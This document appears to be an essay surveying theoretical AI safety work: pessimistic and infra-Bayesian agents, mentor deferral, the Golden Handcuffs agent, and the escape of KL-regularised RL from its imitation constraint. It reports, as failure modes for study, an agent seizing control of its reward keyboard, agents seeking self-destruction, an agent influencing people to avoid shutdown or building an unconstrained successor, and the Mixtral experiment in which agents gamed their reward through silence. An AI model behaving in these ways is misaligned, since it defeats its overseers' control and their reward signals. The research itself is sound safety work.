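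In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), the economist Truman Bewley dropped the assumption that a person can compare any two options. His agent has a set of priors and prefers one option to another only if it is better under every prior. This leaves many pairs of options unranked, so Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent has a status quo and leaves it only for something it prefers.

The two rules can disagree when the status quo is uncertain. Suppose the agent's usual lever gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a new lever always gives 0.4. The maxmin agent switches, because the usual lever's worst-case expected reward is only 0.3. Bewley's agent stays, because the usual lever is better if its probability is 0.7. It would also have stayed with the 0.4 lever if it had started with that one.

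Bewley's status quo resembles the default policy of a dogmatic prior, since the rule favors whatever the agent starts with. But Bewley's agent will switch if experience rules out every probability above 0.35 for the usual lever, because the new lever is then better under all the remaining priors. With a dogmatic prior, no evidence that the agent gathers under its default policy can make it switch.

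### The worst case among plausible environments

The maxmin rule is useless if the agent applies it to all computable environments. The class includes hell, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, avoid this by restricting the worst case to environments that the agent still finds plausible. At each step, their pessimistic agent does the following:

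1. It updates the weights of its environments as any Bayesian agent does, and ranks the environments by weight.
2. It keeps environments from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
3. It calculates each policy's value in every environment it has kept. The lowest of these is the policy's pessimistic value.
4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
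5. It either acts on this policy or defers to a mentor.

Suppose an agent can stay where it is or open a door, and it has four environments left:

| Environment | Weight | Value of staying | Value of opening the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 |

Opening the door has an average value of about 0.79, so AIXI opens it. A pessimistic agent with the same beliefs and β = 0.85 keeps only A and B, where the door is worth at least 0.8, so it opens the door too. If only β changes, to 0.95, the agent must also keep C, where the door is worth only 0.1, so it stays.

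To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one environment and one model of the mentor according to their current weights, then calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct. It defers if this exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, such as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent's pessimistic value is 0.5, the chance of deferring is 20 per cent. If the mentor would earn 0.5 or less, the agent acts for itself.

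The agent also defers to its mentor whenever its pessimistic value is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the "zero condition". For example, if the agent is still considering both of Hutter's environments with heaven and hell swapped, each action has a worst-case value of 0, so it lets the mentor choose.

### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event E can be anything that a program could recognise from the history up to and including the latest action, such as "the robot has just driven off the top of the stairs". According to their "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already caused it.

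The proof relies on an environment called μ_E, which copies the true environment μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 from then on.

The agent's class of environments must contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. Checking for E must also fit within those limits. If the limit is polynomial time, for instance, a polynomial-time check for E is enough. The prior then gives μ_E positive weight. Let c_E be this weight divided by the weight of μ.

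Until E happens, μ_E and μ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. This is the same reason that the agent's experience never shifts the balance in a dogmatic prior.

The weight of μ itself rarely falls far. Misleading evidence can lower it for a while, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/100 of its starting value is at most 1 per cent, and to 1/1,000, at most 0.1 per cent. Under the true environment, the inverse of this weight behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, and by a standard result, a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching £100.

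If the weight of μ never falls too far, the weight of μ_E doesn't either. The environments that the agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β, so it must keep μ_E as long as μ_E's weight exceeds 1 − β. While it does, any policy that would cause E immediately has a pessimistic value of 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If no policy does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses.

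Putting these steps together, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. Suppose c_E = 0.001 and w(μ) = 0.1. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the weight of μ stays above 0.001, so the weight of μ_E stays above one in a million. To limit the chance of failure to 1 per cent, the designer therefore needs β = 0.999999. With β = 0.99999 the bound on that chance rises to 10 per cent, and with β = 0.9999 it reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing.

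Training led by the mentor can help. If it raises the weight of μ to 0.5 before the agent takes over, β = 0.999995 is enough. The training doesn't change c_E as long as the mentor avoids E.

### Events instead of departures

μ_E closely resembles ν, the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's construction, but ν punishes the first departure from a policy that the designer chose, while μ_E punishes an event. The pessimistic agent is free to act differently from any default as long as it doesn't cause an event that it still has reason to fear.

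The designer also doesn't have to give μ_E any extra weight. In the example, μ_E starts with a weight of 0.0001, whereas ν needed about 0.99. That weight would change AIXI's estimates by at most 0.0001, but it is enough for the pessimistic agent, which ignores an environment's weight once it has decided to keep that environment.

The designer also doesn't have to specify E. The class contains a μ_E for every event that a program can detect with little enough computation, including disasters that nobody has thought of. The same 99 per cent applies jointly to all events with a c_E of at least 0.001, because the protection against each depends only on the weight of μ staying high enough.

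A single harmless surprise weakens the pessimistic agent's caution less than it weakens a standard dogmatic prior, which loses all its force. If the agent's mentor takes a wrong turn and nothing bad happens, this refutes only the environments in which that turn ends all rewards. The environment in which taking the staircase ends all rewards keeps its weight relative to μ.

Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary called "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". It concerns the event that someone takes an action the mentor would never take in that situation. The mentor cannot cause this event, so if a program can check for it with little enough computation, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes it either.

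They also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose human operators type in the agent's rewards. The agent gives a weight of 0.7 to the hypothesis that its reward is whatever someone types on the keyboard, and 0.3 to the hypothesis that its reward is the operators' satisfaction. Seizing the keyboard is worth 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second, while ordinary work is worth 0.6 under both. AIXI values the seizure at 0.73, so it seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.9 keeps both hypotheses, values the seizure at its worst case of 0.1, and continues working. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter, and the argument fails if the second hypothesis has too little weight for the agent to keep it.

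### Matching the mentor without copying it

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the pessimistic agent, like Mentee, eventually does about as well as its mentor or better, and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. Both results again require the prior to give some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's policy. The true rewards must also stay above some positive number, so that the zero condition occurs only finitely many times.

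As evidence accumulates, each environment either loses its weight or comes to match the true one in what it predicts will result from the agent's actions. The environments the agent keeps therefore make almost the same predictions, and the worst case among them approaches the truth. If the mentor could still earn much more, the agent would keep deferring, learn what the mentor's policy yields, and then find a policy at least as good.

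These results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

Even an extremely pessimistic agent doesn't always just imitate the mentor. Cohen and Hutter give a counterexample in which the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between two actions, heads and tails. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, so the mentor earns 0.75 on average. Whatever the value of β, the pessimistic agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

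This follows from the performance result, which requires the agent's value to be close to 0.75 or higher at every late enough step. By then the agent almost never defers, so its value depends on its own planned actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that alternated between the two actions would have a value of only about 0.737 whenever tails came next. To meet the requirement, the agent must choose heads more often than an alternating agent would.

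The example also exposes a gap in the safety theorem, which allows an agent to lead up to an event and leave the mentor to complete it. Suppose an observer is testing whether the choices come from a fair coin or from one with a slight bias towards heads, and let E be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen. With the pessimistic agent, E happens with probability 1. By the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent almost certainly doesn't make the final choice that convinces the observer, so the mentor does.

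A designer can only partly close this gap. The theorem also applies to the event "the agent has made E likely", but a program may need far more time to check for that event than for E itself.

### What the guarantee costs

The required β rises steeply with the complexity of the event. Under the standard weights, c_E is about 0.001 if μ_E takes 10 bits more to describe than μ. If μ_E takes 100 bits more, 1 − β has to be about 10⁻³³ for the same 1 per cent chance of failure. So designers have to guess how complicated a definition of the disaster they fear would be, even though they don't have to write one.

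An agent with such a high β keeps an enormous number of environments, many of them absurd. One such environment copies the true one, μ, until step 300 and then gives no reward, whatever the agent does. If it takes 15 bits more to describe than μ, and μ has a weight of 0.1, its weight is about three in a million, so an agent with β = 0.999999 keeps it. At step 300, every policy then has a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent defers. Fifteen bits can single out hundreds of different steps, and the agent defers at each of them, although nothing unusual is happening.

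*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post by Cohen, acknowledges that a pessimistic agent can't act at all if every action could plausibly end badly. Cohen considers this a graceful failure compared with a catastrophe, and proposes making agents pessimistic only about certain questions. For example, an agent could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use ordinary expected values for the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Designers would then have to decide which questions deserve pessimism, which is some of the work the theorem had spared them.

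The agent blocks good events along with bad ones. A medical agent might find a cure that no doctor has tried, but the theorem applies equally to the first use of a cure and the first use of a poison. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reports the same drawback for a related agent, which becomes unable to take some benign actions.

Computation is another obstacle. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates their agent, but it is practical only for very simple classes of environments. *Safety cases for Pessimism* outlines a version for machine learning. An adversary learns a world model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this model. How far the adversary's model may fall short of the best fit plays the role of β.

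Finally, all the results assume that the true environment is in the agent's class. This assumption is mild for an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. It is much stronger for an agent that runs on a real computer, because the world contains that computer and many others, and no model that fits inside the agent can describe them all exactly.

### When no hypothesis describes the whole world

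Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor presented in 2020, is a worst-case approach designed for this problem. Its hypotheses can be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that a lever gives a reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and not how or why the probability varies within that range. The true world can satisfy this hypothesis even if the agent has no full description of it. The agent evaluates each policy by its worst case under each hypothesis, but it can still average over hypotheses with ordinary weights.

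*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first working agent of this kind for simple problems. In one problem, the agent chooses between two levers. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at each step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first lever has paid more often so far, because the mechanism could lower that lever's probability after the switch. A Bayesian agent might choose either lever, depending on its prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

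Worst-case agents need a special rule for learning, because otherwise they may abandon their own plans. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins a prize worth 1. If not, the agent learns only that it isn't yellow, then bets on red or black for the same prize. Before the draw, the agent's best plan is to bet on black, because it then wins if the ball is yellow or black, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on red guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning, because there may be no yellow balls.

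Suppose the agent then hears that the ball isn't yellow and updates each of its priors separately. There may be no black balls, so a bet on black now guarantees nothing, while a bet on red still guarantees 1/3. The agent drops its plan and bets on red.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by carrying forward, under each prior, the reward the agent expected from the cases that didn't occur. For example, the prior with no black balls has 60 yellow ones, so it carries forward an expected reward of 2/3 from the yellow case. When these rewards are included, a bet on black is worth 2/3 under every prior, while a bet on red is still worth only 1/3 under the worst prior, so the agent keeps to its plan.

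Aryal and colleagues also measured how much reward an agent loses by choosing for the worst case. In each run, one lever gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3. In risky worlds, the better lever could also give a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worse case.

When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent that assumed a 99 per cent chance of a risky world had the same median regret, but one that assumed a 1 per cent chance had a median regret of 609.6. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about as much as it would lose by pulling the worse lever 99 times in a safe world. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior had a median regret of 0.4. The worst-case rule therefore protected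 the agent from a badly mistaken prior, but in the mostly safe setting it led to about 100 times as much regret as a correct prior.

Theoretical work has concentrated on how well such agents can learn. In a robust bandit, an adversary responds to each choice of arm by picking any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, and the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret is the total reward it misses compared with the best average it could have guaranteed had it known. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy showed that for a large class of these problems, regret need grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. With 100 times as many rounds, regret grows only about tenfold, so the average regret per round shrinks.

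*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a special case in which an efficient algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It also proves that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, which computer scientists generally take to mean that no efficient algorithm exists.

An agent that prepares for the worst case in this sense can still be willing to explore. A simpler algorithm in the same paper assumes the worst within what it has learned about each arm but is optimistic about what it hasn't learned. If it has no prediction yet for an arm, it plays that arm to learn about it. In a bandit, a bad choice lowers the agent's reward only in the rounds when it makes that choice, but in an environment with traps, this optimism could lead the agent into hell.

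## Can a universal prior produce caution without favouring a chosen policy?

A worst-case rule makes an agent cautious without changing its beliefs. But AIXI's ordinary beliefs already make it slightly cautious, without any designer adding that caution, because a universal mixture leaves some probability unassigned.

The mixture averages over programs, each of which reads the agent's actions and prints an observation and a reward after each one. Some programs print a few of these and then halt, or run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so a universal mixture has to include them. If programs with a combined weight of 0.01 print nothing after the agent's next action, the probabilities of everything the agent might see next add up to only 0.99. (This gap is separate from the shortfall in the prior weights, which makes no difference to the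 agent's decisions.)

### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.01 as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. A dead agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent that maximises value treats this chance exactly like a 1 per cent chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent therefore values death the same as hell, even though nobody has told it about death.

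Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent prefers, but here it can reverse the preference. Suppose a lever always gives 0.5, and another action leads to certain death, which is worth 0. An agent that knows this pulls the lever. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, the lever gives −0.5 at every step. Death is still worth 0, because the program stops printing rewards when the agent dies, so there is nothing to subtract from. Death is now worth as much as the best possible outcome, and the agent chooses it.

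Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and another action is worth more than 0, but seeks certain death when rewards are negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of growing more capable. They add that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

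AIXI doesn't know how dangerous its environment is, and it lowers its estimate of the danger as it survives. Suppose it starts by considering two environments equally likely, identical except that one has a 1 per cent chance of killing the agent at each step and the other is safe. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.99. The agent gives the risky environment a probability of about 0.27 after 100 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI goes on surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course approaches zero, however high the true risk is.

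The fear of untried actions can persist. Suppose one action is always safe and another takes the agent over a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so, like an agent with a dogmatic prior, it never tests whether the jump is fatal. It becomes sure that it will live forever, but not that it would survive a jump.

### Missing probability as ignorance

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* offers another interpretation, in which a program that stops printing may simply have failed to make a prediction, just as a weather model can crash while the weather continues. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. Short programs can stop printing at any point that is easy to describe, such as the thousandth step, and most of these points have nothing to do with the agent's destruction.

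On this view, the missing part is probability that the agent doesn't know how to assign. Suppose the mixture gives a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0.2, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. The probability of the higher reward could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The mixture represents the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the mixture does.

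To evaluate a policy, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a kind of average from imprecise probability theory. It keeps the probabilities that the mixture assigns and places the missing probability on the worst continuation still possible. In effect, this is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule applied to the set of distributions that the mixture allows. If 1 and 0.2 are the only possible rewards, the Choquet integral gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Treating the missing probability as death instead gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56. If a reward of 0 is also possible, both methods give 0.56. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two methods always agree when rewards are never negative and can be 0, the standard setting for AIXI.

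In other settings the two interpretations can favour different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, one action gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the sequence before the reward arrives. With a discount factor of 0.5, always taking the first action has a value of 1. Always taking the second has a value of 2/3 if a silent program is interpreted as death. If silence is interpreted as ignorance, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, so the second policy has a value of 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

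The ignorance interpretation also removes the odd effect of shifting the rewards. If every reward falls by 1, the value of the worst continuation falls by the same amount, so an agent with rewards between −1 and 0 counts missing probability as −1 and has no reason to seek it.

However, Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that an agent doesn't have to assume the worst about what it doesn't know. Solomonoff proposed ignoring the programs that make no prediction and scaling up the remaining probabilities. In the example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375, and the expected reward rises to 0.7. An agent that does this has no reason to be cautious about the missing probability.

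A technical advantage of the worst-case method is that, for a broad class of goals, a program can approach a policy's worst-case value from below. This isn't always possible when the agent assigns its own utilities to histories that end. *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of the work, describes the result as one line of evidence that pessimism about the unknown is natural, and adds that the implications for rationality need further study.

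Whichever interpretation is right, the resulting caution is weak. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a missing probability of 0.01 lowers AIXI's expected value by at most 0.01, so a slightly better reward outweighs it.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) makes small probabilities matter by making the possible loss much larger. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes environments with rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. Hell now means a reward of −L forever. The designer knows that real rewards are never negative, but the agent has to learn this from experience.

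Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent has learned from long experience to expect a value of 0.8 from its usual work. It then thinks of an untried scheme that would either give a reward of 1 forever or lead to hell. The scheme could raise the agent's value by at most 0.2 but could lower it by more than 1,000. The agent rejects the scheme if it gives hell a probability above about 1 in 5,000. An agent whose lowest possible reward was 0 would accept a risk of almost 20 per cent for the same gain.

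The agent averages over environments just as AIXI does, whereas the pessimistic agent uses a worst-case rule. It has one or more trusted mentors and behaves as follows:

- If the highest value it can expect is −1 or lower, it yields to a mentor.
- Otherwise, at step t, it has a probability of t^(−1/3) of handing control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while, so that it can learn from the results.
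- The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected value.

Real rewards are never negative, so the agent can't actually do worse than 0. An expected value of −1 shows that imagined punishments dominate the calculation.

The periods of learning become rarer but longer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has a 10 per cent chance at step 1,000 of starting a period that lasts about 12 steps. At step one million, the chance is 1 per cent and the period lasts about 23 steps. As with Mentee, all deliberate exploration goes through a mentor.

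### Moments that are easy to describe

The agent yields at moments that are new and easy to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen make this precise with stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, and halts at that moment without reading any further.

Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, compare the task to telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. The instruction "take exit N" gets longer as N grows, but "the first exit after the first bridge" stays short even if the bridge is very far away. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver can't tell which exit that is until after passing it.

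Similarly, "the first time the robot drives off the top of the stairs" has low stopping complexity whether it happens at step 10 or step 10 billion. The shortest description of an uneventful moment around step seven million is usually its step number, which takes about 23 bits.

Vovk and Pavlovic (2016), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, introduced this kind of complexity in a theory of prediction inspired by Karl Popper. They represent a law of nature by the sequences of observations that would refute it. A simple law therefore has a short program that reads the observations and halts when the law fails. If the law is that a lamp is always lit, the moment it first goes dark has a low stopping complexity, even if that happens after a million years.

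Few moments in a history can have low stopping complexity, because each program can halt at only one point in that history and there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits. Even an infinite history, for example, contains fewer than 1,024 moments with a stopping complexity below 10 bits. Andreev and colleagues show that this limit on the number of moments is enough to characterise, up to a constant, the version of stopping complexity they study.

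### A small chance of hell at every new event

Any program that halts at a particular moment can trigger a punishment. We can add a stopping program to an ordinary environment and have it read the same history. The new environment returns what the ordinary one would until the stopping program halts, and from then on the reward is −L.

The instructions for combining an environment with a stopping program have a fixed length. If they take 5 bits and the stopping program takes 4, the punishing copy has at least 1/512 of the original environment's weight. Realistic programs would be longer. As with the punishing environments described earlier, experience before the program halts does not change this ratio. A universal mixture contains such a copy of every environment for every stopping program.

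Ebtekar and Cohen add up the threats at a given moment using that moment's stopping probability, the chance that a program made of random bits would halt exactly then. If the moment's stopping complexity is k, this probability is at least 2^(−k), because the shortest program that halts then contributes that much by itself. The agent's probability of being in hell from that moment on is at least a fixed fraction of the stopping probability.

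If the probability of hell is p, the agent's value is at most

1 × (1 − p) − L × p = 1 − (L + 1)p

because no reward exceeds 1. This is −1 or lower whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 1,024, a probability of about 0.00195 is enough, and 1/512 is just above that.

This calculation gives the agent's main safety theorem, Theorem 5. There is a constant C, fixed by the reference machine, such that the agent yields to a mentor at any moment whose stopping probability is at least C/(L + 1). The theorem also covers actions that would bring about such a moment. These actions have an expected value of −1 or lower, and the agent acts for itself only if its best action is worth more than −1, so it never chooses them.

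Corollary 6 applies this to events. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history so far and the latest action, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that does so. The first occurrence of E has a stopping complexity of at most about K(E), because a program can check for E at every step and halt the first time it finds it. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for another constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. Each additional bit in the description of E doubles the required L.

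With a larger L, E must have happened more times before the agent can cause it. Suppose K(E) + C is 10 and L is about a million, roughly 1,000 times the minimum. The agent then can't cause any of the first 37 occurrences of E. It also fears the second and third occurrences because "the second time E happens" and "the third time E happens" are fairly easy to describe too. The fear fades because later occurrences take more bits to specify.

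Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, the one in Corollary 6 has no chance of failing and doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment. Both guarantees cover every sufficiently simple event at once.

The construction uses no default policy. An agent with a dogmatic prior fears only leaving its default, but the Golden Handcuffs agent may become afraid while carrying on as usual. Like the pessimistic agent, it may yield at an uneventful step just because the step's number is easy to describe. Its caution depends on how easy a moment is to describe on the reference machine, which may or may not make the caution less arbitrary.

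### What a larger penalty costs

An agent that yields to a mentor at every step would be safe but useless. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent doesn't do this if the true rewards are never negative. Over its whole life, the expected number of steps at which its value is −1 or lower is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and ln is the natural logarithm.

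The limit exists because the agent learns from false alarms. To expect a value of −1, the agent must give negative rewards a noticeable probability. Each time those rewards fail to appear, the environments that predicted them lose weight. These environments can start with more weight when w is smaller. A larger L lets a smaller probability set off an alarm, so the agent learns less from each false alarm.

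Suppose γ is 0.9 and the true environment has a prior weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. The cost of excluding an event then depends on its complexity:

| K(E) + C | Required L | Limit on expected safety deferrals | Time at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 142,000 | 39 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 145 million | 4.6 years |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 million years |

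These are upper limits, and the agent may defer much less often. They are finite for any L, so an agent that lives long enough eventually acts for itself almost all the time, apart from exploration, which takes up a shrinking share of its time. But a real disaster may need a long description. If describing "the agent has just released a dangerous chemical" takes 1,000 bits, L has to be at least about 10³⁰¹, which makes the limit on deferrals too large to be useful in practice.

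The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor. At each step, Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent's value with what the best mentor could achieve from the same point. They prove that the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) ln T, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero.

The constants in this result are also large. With L = 1,024, a single mentor and the same γ and w as above, the bound is uninformative for about the first 3 × 10²³ steps, because until then it exceeds the total squared shortfall of an agent that misses a full unit of value at every step. The result shows that the agent's caution doesn't prevent it from learning in the long run, but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

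As with Mentee, this comparison doesn't count earlier mistakes. The safety theorem partly addresses this by showing that the agent won't be the first to enter any trap that is simple enough to describe.

### What the handcuffs don't hold

The agent can't run on any computer, because it uses a mixture over all computable environments. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that Cohen and Hutter's limits on computing time would give a computable version. This version would protect against events that a program can recognise quickly, but it would still be very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that designers can adapt neural networks to approximate the agent, since some research suggests that these networks are similarly biased towards simple explanations.

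Like the pessimistic agent, this agent avoids new successes as well as new disasters. More capable or adventurous mentors could set more precedents, but the designers would have to establish that those mentors are safe.

The guarantee also depends on what the mentors do. A mentor that causes a disaster removes the agent's protection against it. This can happen by accident, because a mentor takes over from whatever situation the agent or another mentor has created. If the agent yields while a vehicle is moving fast towards an unfamiliar junction, the mentor may have no safe action left. Corollary 6 doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the agent doesn't take the action that completes the event.

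If an event happens for some other reason, the agent at least hands control to the mentor. Suppose the wind blows a robot off a ledge, and the robot has never fallen before. The fall is easy to describe, so with a large enough L the robot yields immediately. The mentor can then repair the damage or shut the robot down.

Ebtekar and Cohen compare the Golden Handcuffs agent with a proposal for making agents accept a shutdown button. In that proposal, the agent plans as if nobody would ever press the button, so it sees no benefit in protecting or disabling it. But the agent may still notice that people expect the button to work and would recycle a machine that ignored it, and it may try to influence them to avoid being recycled. The Golden Handcuffs agent similarly plans as if it would never yield to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own expected value triggers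 the handover, so nobody has to notice a problem and press a button.

Even if the handover works perfectly, the agent might first build a successor that lacks its constraints. The mentor would then control the original agent but might be unable to stop the successor.

### When open-mindedness weakens a safeguard

The Golden Handcuffs agent is safe because a universal prior always gives some probability to simple, unpleasant surprises. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same property can undermine a safeguard when the agent is uncertain about what a trusted person might do.

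The safeguard is common in the training of language models. Developers first train a model to predict human text, which gives them a base policy. They then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, while penalising or limiting the new policy's distance from the base policy. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average evidence an observer would get from the new policy's actions that they came from that policy rather than the base policy. If the new policy always takes an action to which the base policy gives a probability of 1/1,024, that action adds 10 bits to the divergence. If the base policy gives it a probability of 0, the divergence is infinite.

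This would work well if the base policy were an exact copy of a trusted person, because anything the person would never do would carry an infinite penalty. In practice the base policy is only an imitation learned from examples, and a Bayesian imitator has to allow for behaviour it has never seen.

The proof again uses modified copies. For every model of the trusted person, a universal prior contains a copy that behaves identically until some new event E and then pursues the highest reward it can find. Let Δ be the number of extra bits needed to describe the change. This includes the bits for E, the reward function, and one number that sets the target value, plus a small constant. The copy has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight, and data from before E can't change the ratio.

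A reward-seeking agent can therefore wait for E and then switch to a policy that comes as close as it likes to the highest possible reward. The switch uses at most about Δ bits in total, however long the agent follows the new policy. With Δ = 20, a limit of 20 bits over the agent's whole life still lets it abandon everything the trusted person would have done.

More training data helps very little. As an imitator sees more data, fewer simple events are new to it, so E has to be more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

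In both cases, the universal prior gives significant weight to unlikely but simple possibilities. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, these include punishments severe enough to make it hold back. For the imitator, such possibilities permit actions, because it only has to show that the trusted person might have acted that way. It can therefore pick whichever possibility brings the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral, a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

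The agents with the larger budget learned to say nothing. The student then also stayed silent, and the scoring model treated the empty reply as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agents used much of their budget at the beginning to establish this pattern, and continuing it used almost none. With the smaller budget, the agents moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers keep answering a student with silence even that often. The agent was probably further from real teachers than from the base model. When another language model compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent about 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent about 85 per cent.

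Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, although they spread the same budget over more words. With the smaller budget, empty replies were about as common as in shorter conversations, and with the larger budget they were more common. This supports the argument that an agent uses budget only once to enter a simple pattern. But the experiment doesn't test every step of the theory. In the proof, the agent's behaviour is simple because it is the best way to earn reward, which isn't why silence is simple. Mixtral also isn't explicitly a Bayesian imitator.

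Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to a more cautious imitator. This imitator considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives both 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If any plausible model gives an action a probability of 0, the imitator never takes it.

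As long as the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to do something. Limiting the agent's distance from the imitator is then at least as strict as setting the same limit on its distance from the actual person. The designer can make it as likely as desired that the true model always stays among the plausible ones by keeping even models with very low weights. The agent may then have to ask for help often at first, though the probability of asking approaches zero over time.

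Computation is again the obstacle. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build this imitator, so they couldn't test it. Several models trained side by side might approximate the list of plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

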